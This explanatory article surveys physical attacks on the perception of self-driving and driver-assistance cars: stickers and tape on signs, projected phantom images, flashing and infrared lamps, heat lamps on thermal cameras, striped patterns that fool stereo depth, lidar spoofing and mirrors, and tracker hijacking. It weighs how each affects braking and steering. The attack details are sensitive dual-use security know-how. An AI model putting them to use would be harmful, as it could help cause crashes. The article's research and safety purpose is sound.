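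The new measures raise the estimated success of appearing attacks. When the attacker knew the detector, SIB's hiding attack had seemed about three times as effective as its appearing attack, counted by frames. Under the new measures, the appearing attack succeeds in 87.6% of approaches and the hiding attack in 45.1%. Against the six other detectors, the figures are 64.2% and 12.4%. Ma and colleagues' success with DiffSign on two production cars fits this pattern, although they didn't examine whether those cars stored signs in this way.

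Some refinements also look unnecessary under the new measures. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues nested one pattern inside another so that a false sign would work at both short and long range. When Wang and colleagues added this to RP2's appearing attack, the average over frames rose by 22 percentage points, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

The road test does not show that memorisation decided the outcome in the 28 failures. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be a major factor, because the six-detector average of 12.6% is much closer to the observed 6.67% than the published 51.6% is. But the car that did not store signs resisted all six patterns, and both successes were on a car that did. Something else must have protected the car that did not store signs, most likely a network that the patterns didn't transfer to, and the same could be true of the others. The arithmetic is still a sound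 reason why hiding attacks should be harder on most of these cars.

It also leaves open what happens when an attack makes a car read one sign as another. The attack has to work at a distance if the system keeps its first reading, but close up if later readings replace earlier ones. Wang and colleagues did not test such attacks, but one of the best-known attacks on a production car was of this kind.

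### What earlier demonstrations found, and how the makers replied

In 2019 and 2020, three teams made production systems do more alarming things than miss a sign. The teams chose their own targets and conditions and mostly published what worked, so their results show that such behavior is possible but not how often it would occur.

In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, attacked the lane recognition of a Tesla Model S. The researchers had already broken into the car's driving computer, so they could feed it images and read the network's output, giving them far more access than a passer-by would have. They first tried to hide a lane line. Faint changes to the image had almost no effect. Patches on the road around the line removed it from the car's display, but the researchers judged that a driver would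 notice the patches. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

Creating a false lane was much easier. With its automatic steering on, the car treated a few small stickers on the ground at a junction as the continuation of its lane and steered into the lane for oncoming traffic. The researchers concluded that the car relied only on the camera's lane detection to steer, and that a rule against following a lane into oncoming traffic would have prevented the error. Appearing attacks were again easier than hiding attacks, although this experiment did not involve stored road signs.

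Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern, because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the wheel or brakes and should always be ready to. The company had already released security updates to block the break-in that let the researchers steer the car remotely, but it announced no change to lane recognition. The researchers had also triggered the automatic wipers with a pattern on a television screen. Tesla dismissed this test because the screen stood directly in front of the windscreen.

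*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the security company McAfee, describes 18 months of work that got two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, to read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. Both cars used a camera system from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology. The team started with stickers designed to fool its own classifier and found that they also worked on the cars. It then removed them one by one and found that a single strip of black tape, about 5 centimetres long, across part of the 3 was enough to cause the misreading.

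The error reached the cruise control, which could take its target speed from the sign reader. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that both cars sped up by that amount. According to McAfee, however, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it got there. The effect seemed to occur only with the first version of the cruise control, and only when the driver switched it on by double-tapping a lever.

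Mobileye replied that the altered sign could also fool a human, and it did not consider the trick an attack. It has a point, because by the end the researchers had stopped using an optimised pattern and had instead changed the shape of a digit, producing a poor 35 that looked somewhat like an 85. But a person would still have found 85 mph implausible on a 35 mph road, and neither the camera nor the cruise control checked whether the speed was plausible.

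Mobileye also said it had built the camera to assist a human driver, and that autonomous cars would use maps and other data too, according to *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020). Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Owners could not upgrade to the newer hardware, so cars with the old camera kept the weakness. McAfee briefly tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, and the tape did not fool it. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and in 2020 its newest cars did not appear to read speed limit signs. That has since changed, as the 2023 Model 3 on Wang and colleagues' list of candidates shows.

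The third team, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), used ordinary pictures of people and signs instead of patterns. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, they projected these pictures, which they call phantoms, onto a surface or inserted them into a video advertisement. A Tesla Model X on cruise control braked from 18 mph to 14 mph for a pedestrian projected onto the road. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* reports that projected lane markings also led the car towards oncoming traffic.

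Phantom images had to last only 0.42 seconds to fool the Tesla reliably and an eighth of a second to fool a Mobileye 630, an add-on device that warns the driver, according to WIRED's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* (2020). Ars Technica's *Signs from above* gives 0.1 seconds for the Mobileye. The Mobileye rejected signs of the wrong shape but accepted ones of the wrong colour or size. The attacks were more likely to succeed at dusk and at night, when projections show up better, than in daylight.

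In *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) tested an attack on a newer version of Tesla's computer. They inserted a stop sign into half a second of a fast-food advertisement and played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road, and the car stopped. The television stood in for a hacked roadside billboard. The team did not test a real billboard, which would be larger, further away and off to one side.

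Mobileye told the researchers that there was no flaw to fix, because the device had seen an image of a sign and should accept it. Tesla at first declined to comment, saying that some of the work relied on an experimental stop-sign function that the researchers had switched on by altering the car's settings. The researchers conceded this and left that early stop-sign test out of their first paper, but said that the braking for the pedestrian and the swerve had not depended on the function. Tesla later removed the experimental code. In October 2020, after the billboard work, Tesla repeated that Autopilot is for "a fully attentive driver" who is ready to take over. Mirsky replied that people do not use it that way.

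The makers gave much the same defence each time, that a human is driving and will correct the error. At Level 2 the driver is responsible, but has little time to react when a car brakes without warning or steers towards oncoming traffic. The defence doesn't apply at Level 4, where the car doesn't rely on a human to correct it. None of the three demonstrations tested a Level 4 car, so they provide no direct evidence about driverless taxis, which use more sensors and often detailed maps.

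### Has anyone done this on a public road?

The studies and news reports covered here include no confirmed public case of malicious use. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote in January of that year that nobody had yet encountered attacks of this kind in the wild. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by anything in the Keen Security Lab research. Both statements are old, and Tesla's covers only one set of attacks. A brief search of news coverage from 2021 to late 2026 also found no confirmed malicious use, but it was too limited to rule it out.

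An attack could also go unrecognised. If it used a projected image or a few frames of video, the driver may know only that the car braked for no apparent reason. Stickers stay at the scene, but someone has to connect them with what the car did. Many people who saw McAfee's taped sign did not realise that anyone had altered it. Attacks that hide objects from the car would be even harder to notice, since drivers rarely report a missing dashboard icon.

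Cases are also likely to be few so far because someone who wants to cause a crash has simpler means, such as removing a stop sign, which works on human drivers too. Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's threat research, told Beene in 2020 that attackers were unlikely to bother "until we have truly autonomous vehicles". Driverless taxis have since entered commercial service, so his reassurance is now weaker, though nothing here shows that anyone has tried these methods on them.

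Accidental misreadings, however, have been documented. In 2016, a Tesla's driver-assistance system confused the white side of a truck with the bright sky behind it, and the Tesla's driver died. Nobody had altered the truck or intended to deceive the car. The crash is evidence that perception can fail dangerously in ordinary traffic, and it should be classed with natural corruption and gaps in training rather than with attacks. Investigators may not always be able to tell accidents from attacks so easily. Dirt or wear could make a 3 on a speed-limit sign look like an 8, and the car's record of the limit it read would look the same as if someone had altered the sign deliberately.

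## When does a perception error become a dangerous manoeuvre?

A perception error becomes dangerous when it lasts until the car can no longer correct it. Missing a stop sign in a single frame changes almost nothing, because the detector can still find it in the next. Whether a longer run of errors matters depends on the software after the detector, the car's speed and its brakes. When researchers included these factors in tests of well-known stop-sign attacks, the attacks no longer affected the simulated car. Attacks designed to target the whole system have since been much more effective.

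### Between the detector and the wheels

The tracker is the first stage that can filter out a detection error. It usually starts tracking an object only after the detector has reported it in *H* consecutive frames, and drops it only after the detector has missed it in *R* consecutive frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo et al., 2023) lists settings of *H* = 4 and *R* = 6 for Baidu Apollo and *H* = 3 and *R* = 5 for Autoware.AI, both open-source driving systems, and *H* = 4 and *R* = 40 for a research tracker.

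Both rules suppress some errors and prolong others. Waiting for *H* frames filters out a false object that flickers, but it also delays the response to a real object that an attack hides in some frames. Keeping a record for *R* frames bridges short gaps in detection, but it also keeps a false object in the record after the attack has ended. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, a tracker with *R* = 6 keeps a vanished object while the car travels about 3 metres, and one with *R* = 40 keeps it for about 19 metres.

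Because of these rules, a small change in an attack's per-frame success rate can greatly change the outcome. Suppose the car covers 25 metres at 50 km/h, which gives the detector 54 frames, and the tracker needs four detections in a row to confirm a sign. If an attack hides the sign in half the frames, at random, the tracker still confirms it in about 85% of approaches. If the attack hides it in 70% of frames, the figure falls to 26%, and at 90% it is below 1%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because neighbouring frames look alike and real misses therefore come in streaks.

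### Stopping from 50 km/h

The planner can act on a late detection only if the car still has room to stop. With speed *v*, a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car travels 4.2 metres during a 0.3-second delay. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 16.1 metres, so the car needs about 20 metres to stop. To make the car run a stop sign, a hiding attack has to keep the sign out of the tracker's record until the car is about 20 metres from the line. If the detector recovers any later, the car will still cross the line.

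| Speed | Distance covered in 0.3 s | Stopping distance at 6 m/s² | Stopping distance at 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.5 m | 8 m | 13 m |
| 50 km/h | 4.2 m | 20 m | 33 m |
| 70 km/h | 5.8 m | 37 m | 61 m |
| 100 km/h | 8.3 m | 73 m | 122 m |

Higher speed helps the attacker. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a fast car has to detect the sign from further away, where the sign covers few pixels and the detector may miss it even without an attack.

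The table uses Wang and colleagues' decelerations for hard and gentle braking. At 50 km/h, a planner that prefers gentle braking would start to slow down 33 metres before the line. If the sign enters the record late, the planner can still stop by braking hard at 20 metres. Because of this margin of about 12 metres, or 0.9 seconds, a short perception error leads only to an uncomfortable stop.

Emergency braking can reduce the harm when the car has missed an obstacle. A car travelling at 50 km/h that first detects a pedestrian 15 metres ahead can't stop in time, but the formula above gives an impact speed of about 29 km/h. Emergency braking is little help with a missed stop sign, because there may be nothing in the car's path until another vehicle crosses it. If the car detects an obstacle that isn't there, the emergency stop is itself the dangerous manoeuvre, particularly with a lorry close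 behind.

### The first tests of hiding attacks on a whole system

Most research on hiding attacks had counted the frames in which a detector failed. *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reported early results from a closed-loop test, in which the driving system's decisions change what it sees next. Two known stop-sign attacks, RP2 and FTE, did not affect the driving. The full 2023 study covered five pairings of attack and detector.

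For that study, the team printed full-size altered signs, placed them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then ran a simulator that supplied perfect sign detections, and deleted some at random to match the measured rates. A tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, drove the simulated car towards the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

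The car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each speed with any of the five pairings, even though the most successful attack, RP2 against the detector YOLO v2, hid the sign in 71.2% of frames on average across the bands. Wang and colleagues explain that the attacks were weak at the distances where the car had to start braking. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres YOLO v3 detected the sign altered by the SIB attack in 90.4% of frames.

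Their measurements also show that the 71.2% came mostly from the detector's short range rather than from the attack. YOLO v2 did not detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, and five of the nine distance bands lay beyond that. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the genuine one.

The team then redesigned the attacks around the car's approach. Earlier methods had practised on all apparent sign sizes equally, but a car at constant speed sees a small, distant sign for most of the approach. If the camera takes *η* frames a second and has focal length *f*, and the sign has real size *L*, the number of frames *F* per unit of apparent size *s* is

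$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}$$

so a given size turns up a quarter as often as one half as large. The team weighted the sizes accordingly and practised only on the distances between first detection and the last point for braking. Either change alone raised the violation rate by 20 to 28 percentage points on average, and both together by about 70.

Attacks succeeded more often at higher speeds, roughly as the stopping distances suggest. Against YOLO v5, the redesigned FTE attack made the car run the sign in 10% of trials at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. Reaching even 10% at 25 mph required an extra adjustment to the pattern, because the first redesign worked in only about 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres.

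The original attacks' complete failure also depended on hard braking. In a further test at 35 mph, with braking limited to 3.4 m/s², the unmodified FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's, compared with none at 6 m/s². With only ten runs per setting, zero violations is also compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

An attack involving pedestrians did cause collisions. An older T-shirt pattern for hiding a person, used without any redesign, led to collisions in 47% of runs on average across three detectors and three speeds. The team added the pattern to video digitally, so the figure doesn't account for any loss of effectiveness from printing or creased fabric. Production cars that keep a sign in memory after one clear view, as described in the previous section, should be harder to fool about stop signs than this simulated car, but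 that memory would not help with a pedestrian they had never detected.

### Attacking the detector and the tracker together

An attack needs to succeed in far fewer frames if it can make the tracker continue the error. *ControlLoc*, a 2025 conference paper by Ma, Wang and colleagues, developed the tracker attack that Wang had described in his dissertation. The attack shows its pattern on a screen on the back of a vehicle, because the pattern has to change from one frame to the next.

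The screen shows an ordinary advertisement with a few altered frames. The pattern in the first altered frame makes the detector report the vehicle slightly to one side of its true position. The false box still overlaps the old one enough for the tracker to conclude that the same vehicle is moving sideways. Patterns in the next frames hide the vehicle from the detector, so the tracker continues the false movement without correction. When the advertisement returns to normal, the detector finds the vehicle again, but the tracker's record has drifted too far away to match. The tracker needs *H* frames to confirm the real vehicle as a new object, and may keep the false record for up to *R* frames.

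An attacker can make a vehicle ahead seem to move out of the way, and the car may then drive into it. The attacker can also make a vehicle parked at the roadside seem to move into the lane, which may cause the car to make an emergency stop.

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on recorded driving scenes with four detectors and four trackers. It succeeded in 98.1% of cases and needed 2.8 frames on average. Success meant that the tracker could no longer match the real vehicle to any existing record, not that a crash occurred. For the physical test, they put a 32-inch monitor on a real vehicle and filmed it in 72 combinations of position, light and background. The attack worked in 79% of clips overall. The rate was 87% on a cloudy day, 77% in sun and 73% at night, when the screen caused glare.

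The researchers measured how far the attack displaced the tracker's record and injected that displacement into Apollo in a simulator. The simulated car hit the vehicle ahead in about 72% of runs. The paper gives the rate of unnecessary emergency stops as 96.3% in its summary but 82.9% in its detailed results. In runs without an attack, the car neither hit the vehicle ahead nor made an unnecessary emergency stop.

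As speed rose, collisions became more likely and emergency stops less likely. At low speed, the tracker could recover before the car reached the obstacle, while a fast car could pass the parked vehicle before the false movement had brought it into the car's lane.

These rates assume an attacker who fully knows the detector and the tracker's rule for matching boxes, and who can film the road beforehand. Ma and colleagues did not test a commercial car. They suggest managing unmatched records more strictly, which would shorten the effect, but keeping those records for less time would also make a car more likely to lose track of a real pedestrian who briefly steps behind a parked van.

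### Which failures researchers have demonstrated

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for papers that followed an attack from the altered input to a failure of the whole vehicle. Their database search covered 2017 to January 2024, so it predates ControlLoc. It returned 9,748 papers, and after filtering and following up references they kept 21. The main chains for cars were these:

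| Error in the network | What the car did |
|---|---|
| Missed a vehicle, pedestrian, traffic cone or sign | Hit the object or ran the stop sign |
| Reported a false vehicle, person or sign | Braked suddenly, stopped or changed lane |
| Followed a false lane line or chose a wrong steering angle | Left the road or entered the oncoming lane |
| Misread the colour of a traffic light | Ran a red light or stopped abruptly |
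| Took too long to process each frame | Lost track of another car and hit it |

For cars, almost all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only two of the 21 papers report attacks on a real production car. One is the phantom-image work by Nassi and colleagues. In the other, marks on the road steered a Tesla Model S into the opposite lane, much like an earlier attack by Keen Security Lab.

The papers also cover the driving software unevenly. Thirteen describe attacks on perception, seven on models that turn images directly into steering commands, and one on planning. None describes an attack on the learned parts of localisation (working out where the car is) or control. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues infer from such counts that object detection and tracking are the most vulnerable part of the system. The counts could equally reflect convenience, since researchers already had many ready-made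 attacks on image networks, as noted in the taxonomy.

The taxonomy can't be used to estimate how often a detector error leads to a crash, because it includes only papers that reported a failure of the vehicle. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found little research on why some network errors don't cause the vehicle to fail. That question matters most for safety engineering, because an engineer who knows which stage stopped an error can check that the next software update hasn't weakened that stage.

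### How realistic are simulated attacks?

A simulator lets researchers crash a car hundreds of times and change one condition at a time, which they can't safely do on a road. The weak point is how they add the attack to the simulation. ControlLoc and a study by Wang and colleagues used errors measured from printed signs or real screens. This preserves the effects of a real camera, but deleting detections at random loses the streaks of missed detections that matter to a tracker.

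Many other studies paste the pattern onto finished images. The simulator draws a plain coloured area, like a green screen, and software then finds its corners and fills it with the pattern. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) show in *ALLUDE* that an error of a couple of pixels in finding the corners can noticeably change the pattern from one frame to the next, which would not happen with a printed poster. They argue that this inconsistency makes attacks look stronger than they are. The pasted pattern also doesn't respond properly to the scene's lighting.

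The researchers' own system, ALLUDE, applies the pattern to the object's surface before the simulator draws the scene. They sampled 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack method, and discarded 14 in which the detector missed even the unaltered object. The attack succeeded in 40 of the remaining 86. It worked on traffic lights in all eight cases, but on stop signs in only three of ten and on pedestrians in one of ten. The success rate was 78% with a fixed, raised camera, but 20% with one that flew over the object.

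A control test shows that such results can mislead. Phute and colleagues covered a car with a texture optimised against DETR, one of the detectors. From a fixed viewpoint, this texture hid the car completely in all nine weather conditions. A random texture also hid it completely at night and in heavy fog, and almost completely in heavy rain, so the optimisation added little or nothing in those conditions. When the camera flew over the car or circled close to it, the random texture did slightly better than the optimised one.

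ALLUDE tests only detectors, and its camera circles or flies past objects instead of driving towards them. *MetAdv*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), is meant to cover the rest of the chain. It runs an attack in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, then with physical hardware connected, and finally with real vehicles, including several production models. The platform records each time a person takes over, which would help to check the makers' claim that an attentive driver will correct the error. MetAdv combines images from two renderers, one for the attacked object and one for the background, so it may share some of the problems with pasted patterns. The paper reports no attack results, so it is not yet clear how closely the simulated and physical tests agree.

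## Do other sensors and better cameras close the gap?

Other sensors and better cameras close only part of the gap. A second kind of sensor makes it much harder to hide a solid object, such as a pedestrian or a parked van, but lidar and radar are little help in reading signs and traffic lights. The features that help better cameras cope with darkness or harsh contrast also give attackers new ways to spoil the image.

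### Attacks on how the image forms

Printed patterns exploit what a network has learned, but other attacks interfere earlier, while the camera is turning light into an image. A diagram in Kühr (2024) lists more than half a dozen corrections on the sensor chip alone, and a separate processor then adjusts colour and exposure. Some of these steps rely on assumptions about the incoming light, and an attacker who violates one of those assumptions can damage the image without knowing anything about the network.

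High dynamic range (HDR) cameras are designed for scenes that contain both deep shadow and bright light. Many of them take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them into one image, which works only if the lighting stays constant throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) violated this condition by pointing a flashing lamp at the camera. They cite a commercial sensor with exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. If a lamp flashes briefly every 10 milliseconds, the longest exposure collects about five flashes, while the shortest catches one in only about 8% of frames. The exposures then give inconsistent measurements of the scene's brightness, and the merged image can come out far too dark even though the lamp has added light.

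The effect varied widely between cameras. The researchers tested seven cameras indoors in dim light, with a 2-watt lamp 2 metres away. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a home security camera were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of the same brightness. Three other cameras mostly produced brighter images. One camera was not using HDR, yet 27% of its frames lost at least half their brightness, so HDR can't be the only cause. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and almost disappeared in daylight. At 50 km/h a car covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so a fixed lamp at the roadside would disturb about 20 frames.

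The eighth camera belonged to a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software openpilot. The researchers installed it in a parked car and put the lamp 3 metres in front. Openpilot's screen normally showed a red, blocked path when there was an obstacle ahead, but under the flashing light it showed no path. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter, with glare around them. The researchers did not examine openpilot's internal detections, so they could not tell whether it had missed the cone.

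A second attack uses near-infrared light, which people can't see but ordinary image sensors can detect. A filter would block it, but carmakers often leave the filter out because it costs money, weakens vision in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected infrared patterns onto traffic signs from 2 metres away. The signs looked normal to people, but a camera without a filter recorded altered colours. When the researchers drove a camera towards the signs at 30 km/h, starting 30 metres away, the software misread a stop sign as the intended speed limit in 84.5% of frames. Success rates for four other goals, such as hiding the sign, ranged from 84% to 98%.

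The team trained these networks itself and ran them on cropped frames, so the tests share some of the limits of the early sticker experiments. Daylight also weakens the attack. The lamp produced clear patterns only up to about 1,100 lux on the sign, typical of a heavily overcast day. Zimmer and colleagues reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla, among others.

Electromagnetic injection disrupts a camera without using light. The camera sends each row of pixels as a separate packet, and a strong signal close to its circuits can make some packets disappear. Each pixel records only red, green or blue, in a pattern that alternates from row to row. When a row goes missing, the software assigns the wrong colours to the rows around it, and coloured strips appear across the image. In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (AAAI 2025), Liao, Yan and colleagues added simulated strips to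 10,000 photographs of roads. On motorways, 13 to 20 strips cut the average precision of three detection models from 0.74–0.78 to 0.21–0.24. The same models' scores for marking out the drivable road surface fell less, from about 0.92 to 0.79, so a car might stay on the road but fail to detect other vehicles.

The team compared its simulated strips with 300 images from real injections and found no significant difference in how much the two harmed detectors. It did not test a car. Earlier work that Liao and colleagues cite used a device as small as a credit card, but the attacker had to place it close to the camera.

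Thermal cameras detect heat instead of visible light, which makes them useful for finding pedestrians at night or in fog. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Heat is On*, found three weaknesses in them and exploited all three with an ordinary heat lamp. One is that a very hot object can reduce the contrast in the rest of the image. The camera has to fit a wide range of temperatures into 256 shades of grey, and in varied scenes it often makes brightness proportional to temperature. Suppose a scene ranges from 20 to 35°C, with a pedestrian at 33°C against a background at 25°C. With proportional brightness, the 8-degree difference between them covers about half of the grey scale. A lamp at 240°C widens the range from 15 degrees to 220, and the same difference then covers less than 4% of the scale.

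The team tested this on a car travelling at 40 km/h from 50 metres away towards a pedestrian beside the lamp. With two of the three cameras, the detectors missed the pedestrian in 93% to 100% of images. With the third, which uses a different method to adjust contrast, they missed the pedestrian in 43% to 78%.

The second weakness is that thermal cameras recalibrate every few minutes to remove sensor noise. If a hot, human-shaped object is in view during recalibration, the camera treats it as noise and keeps correcting for it after it has gone, which leaves a silhouette in the image until the next calibration. To create the silhouette, the researchers had to hold the heat source within 3 metres of the camera for a few seconds to about 90 seconds. At 40 km/h, the detectors then reported a false pedestrian in at least 55% of images with the most resistant camera and at least 91% with the least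 resistant. The third attack produces a false pedestrian through reflections inside the lens. It worked only within about 2 metres, and the team tested it at walking pace.

### Stripes that change the measured distance

Stereo cameras are a cheaper way than lidar to measure distance. They have two lenses side by side, and an object appears in a slightly different position in each image. For lenses a distance *B* apart with a focal length of *f* pixels, an object whose position differs by *d* pixels is at a distance of

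$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

To find *d*, the software takes a small area of the left image and searches along the same row of the right image for the best match. Regular stripes match equally well in several places. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as

$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns)$$

where *C* measures the mismatch at pixel *x*, *s* is the width of one repeat of the pattern and *n* is any whole number.

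Suppose the lenses are 12 centimetres apart and the focal length is 1,000 pixels. An object 10 metres away then has a *d* of 12 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, values of 8 and 16 match about as well as 12, and they would put the object at 15 or 7.5 metres. As the car approaches, the stripes and *d* grow in the same proportion, so the false distance remains 1.5 or 0.75 times the true one.

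An ambiguous match alone does not give the attacker control over the measured distance. *DepthVanish* tested a simple repeated pattern 7 metres from the camera, and the software still measured 7.1 metres. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) found that the way stereo cameras sample and calibrate their images affects the result. A likely explanation is that rounding a stripe's edge to whole pixels, and then resampling both images to line them up, can make a wrong match score slightly better than the right one. By choosing the pattern, the team could closely control the measured distance without the optimisation that adversarial patches need.

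With a ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They also tested a second commercial camera, two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with lidar. The conventional algorithms are vulnerable too, so the weakness is not limited to trained networks. The stripes of a fence can cause the same error without an attacker, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026).

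For the driving test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was. Half a second of projection was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system. At 30 frames a second, that is 15 frames, well above the three or four that the trackers in Autoware.AI and Apollo need to confirm an object. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked at up to 40 km/h. *DoubleStar* (2021) earlier produced false obstacles by shining strong lights at a stereo camera, which matched two different lights as if they were one object.

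Making an obstacle seem farther away could be worse than causing a false stop. With the braking figures from the previous section, a car at 40 km/h needs 13.6 metres to stop. If its software overestimates distances by half and the planner brakes as late as possible, the car starts braking 9.1 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 27 km/h. This is a calculated result, and the road test produced unnecessary braking, not a collision.

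### How much does a second sensor add?

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, and the car brakes if either detects one. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. In practice, some causes affect both. Fog scatters laser pulses as well as hiding people from cameras, mud can cover both lenses, and both networks may have trained on data that lacked people in wheelchairs. If a share *β* of each sensor's misses comes from such common causes, and *p* is the miss rate of each sensor, the chance that both miss is

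$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 5%, this comes to 0.000051, or about 1 in 20,000. That is about 20 times better than one sensor, but about 50 times worse than if the two sensors failed independently. Common causes account for 98% of the total, so halving *p* for both sensors would only halve the total unless *β* also fell. The 5% is illustrative, not measured.

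An object built to fool both sensors is a deliberate common cause of failure. When it works, the second sensor gives no extra protection. Even rare attacks can account for most of the misses. If independent failures caused both sensors to miss in 1 encounter in a million, and 1 encounter in 100,000 involved an attack that always fooled both, the attacks would add ten times as many misses as the independent failures.

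The benefit also depends on how the car resolves disagreements between its sensors. The table assumes that each sensor misses 1 in 1,000 real objects and reports a false object equally often, and that errors are independent except where an attacker has fooled one sensor.

| The car accepts an object if reported by | Misses, no attack | Misses, one sensor fooled | False objects, no attack | False objects, one sensor fooled |
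|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor | 1 in 1,000 | Always | 1 in 1,000 | Always |
| Either of two sensors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | Always |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in 500 | Always | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two of three sensors | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 500 |

A simple rule for combining two sensors can protect against hiding attacks or appearing attacks, but not both. Three sensors can protect against both, although the system does somewhat worse when one of them is fooled than a single sensor that hasn't been fooled.

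Many fusion networks learn from data how much weight to give each sensor instead of following an explicit rule. In their heat study, Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two models that combine thermal and visible images. They digitally added human-shaped reflections to the thermal images only. The models reported a false pedestrian in up to 98.0% and 91.1% of cases, even though the visible images showed nobody there. The extra sensor therefore gave the attacker another way to fool these models. The team suggests that the first model had learned to favour thermal features because visible images are often poor at night.

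Other results are more favourable to fusion. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect on vehicles with several sensors, and identified lidar as the component that most needs protection. Domeke and colleagues note that their flashing light does not affect lidar or radar, which could still detect a pedestrian. But they warn that a fusion system may keep relying on a corrupted camera if its images arrive in the right format and trigger no fault. They did not test this on a vehicle with several sensors.

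### Attacks on lidar and on combined sensors

Lidar measures how long a laser pulse takes to return, so an attacker can create false points by sending pulses back at chosen times. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that earlier attacks of this kind did not disrupt systems that combined lidar with a camera, but that attacks could succeed if the false points were in line with a real object. A camera's box around a car gives its direction but only a rough idea of its distance, so an attacker can place false lidar points anywhere in the cone of space behind that box, creating a false distance without contradicting the camera. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that this "frustum attack" worked against three lidar-only designs and three that used both sensors, and that it evaded three specialised defences.

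Laser attacks on lidar were long hard to carry out in practice because the laser had to be aimed at a moving car. Sato and colleagues solved this in 2025 with a system that tracked the car's lidar automatically. Their attack removed real points from the lidar's data instead of adding false ones. Against a car driving at 60 km/h, it hid an object in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres away, which is about its braking distance.

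Some attacks on lidar use mirrors instead of lasers. Lidar calculates an object's position as if each pulse had travelled in a straight line, so a mirror can make it record an object in the wrong place or miss a surface. Yahia, Alla and colleagues used mirrors this way in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025). A solid object leaves a gap in the point cloud behind it, like a shadow. In *Invisible but Detected* (2025), Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues used mirror sheets to imitate these shadows and make detectors report objects that weren't there. At distances of 1 to 14 metres, the sheets removed nearly all the lidar points from the area they covered.

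A single object can also fool both camera and lidar. In 2021, Cao and colleagues optimised the shape of ordinary-looking objects, such as a traffic cone, so that both the camera and lidar networks missed them. Changing an object's shape alters both its laser reflections and its appearance, which a flat sticker can't do. The team 3D-printed the objects and tested them with real sensors. In simulation, a car controlled by a complete driving system hit them in every run.

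The perspective-shift attack, which a team from Munich presented at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026, works on both cameras and lidar because both need light to pass through an exposed surface. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes how the attacker sticks a special tape over the sensor. The attacker has to touch the car, but both sensors are accessible from outside, and owners rarely inspect them. A fleet operator could check for tape before each trip more easily than it could check every roadside for altered signs.

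### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar?

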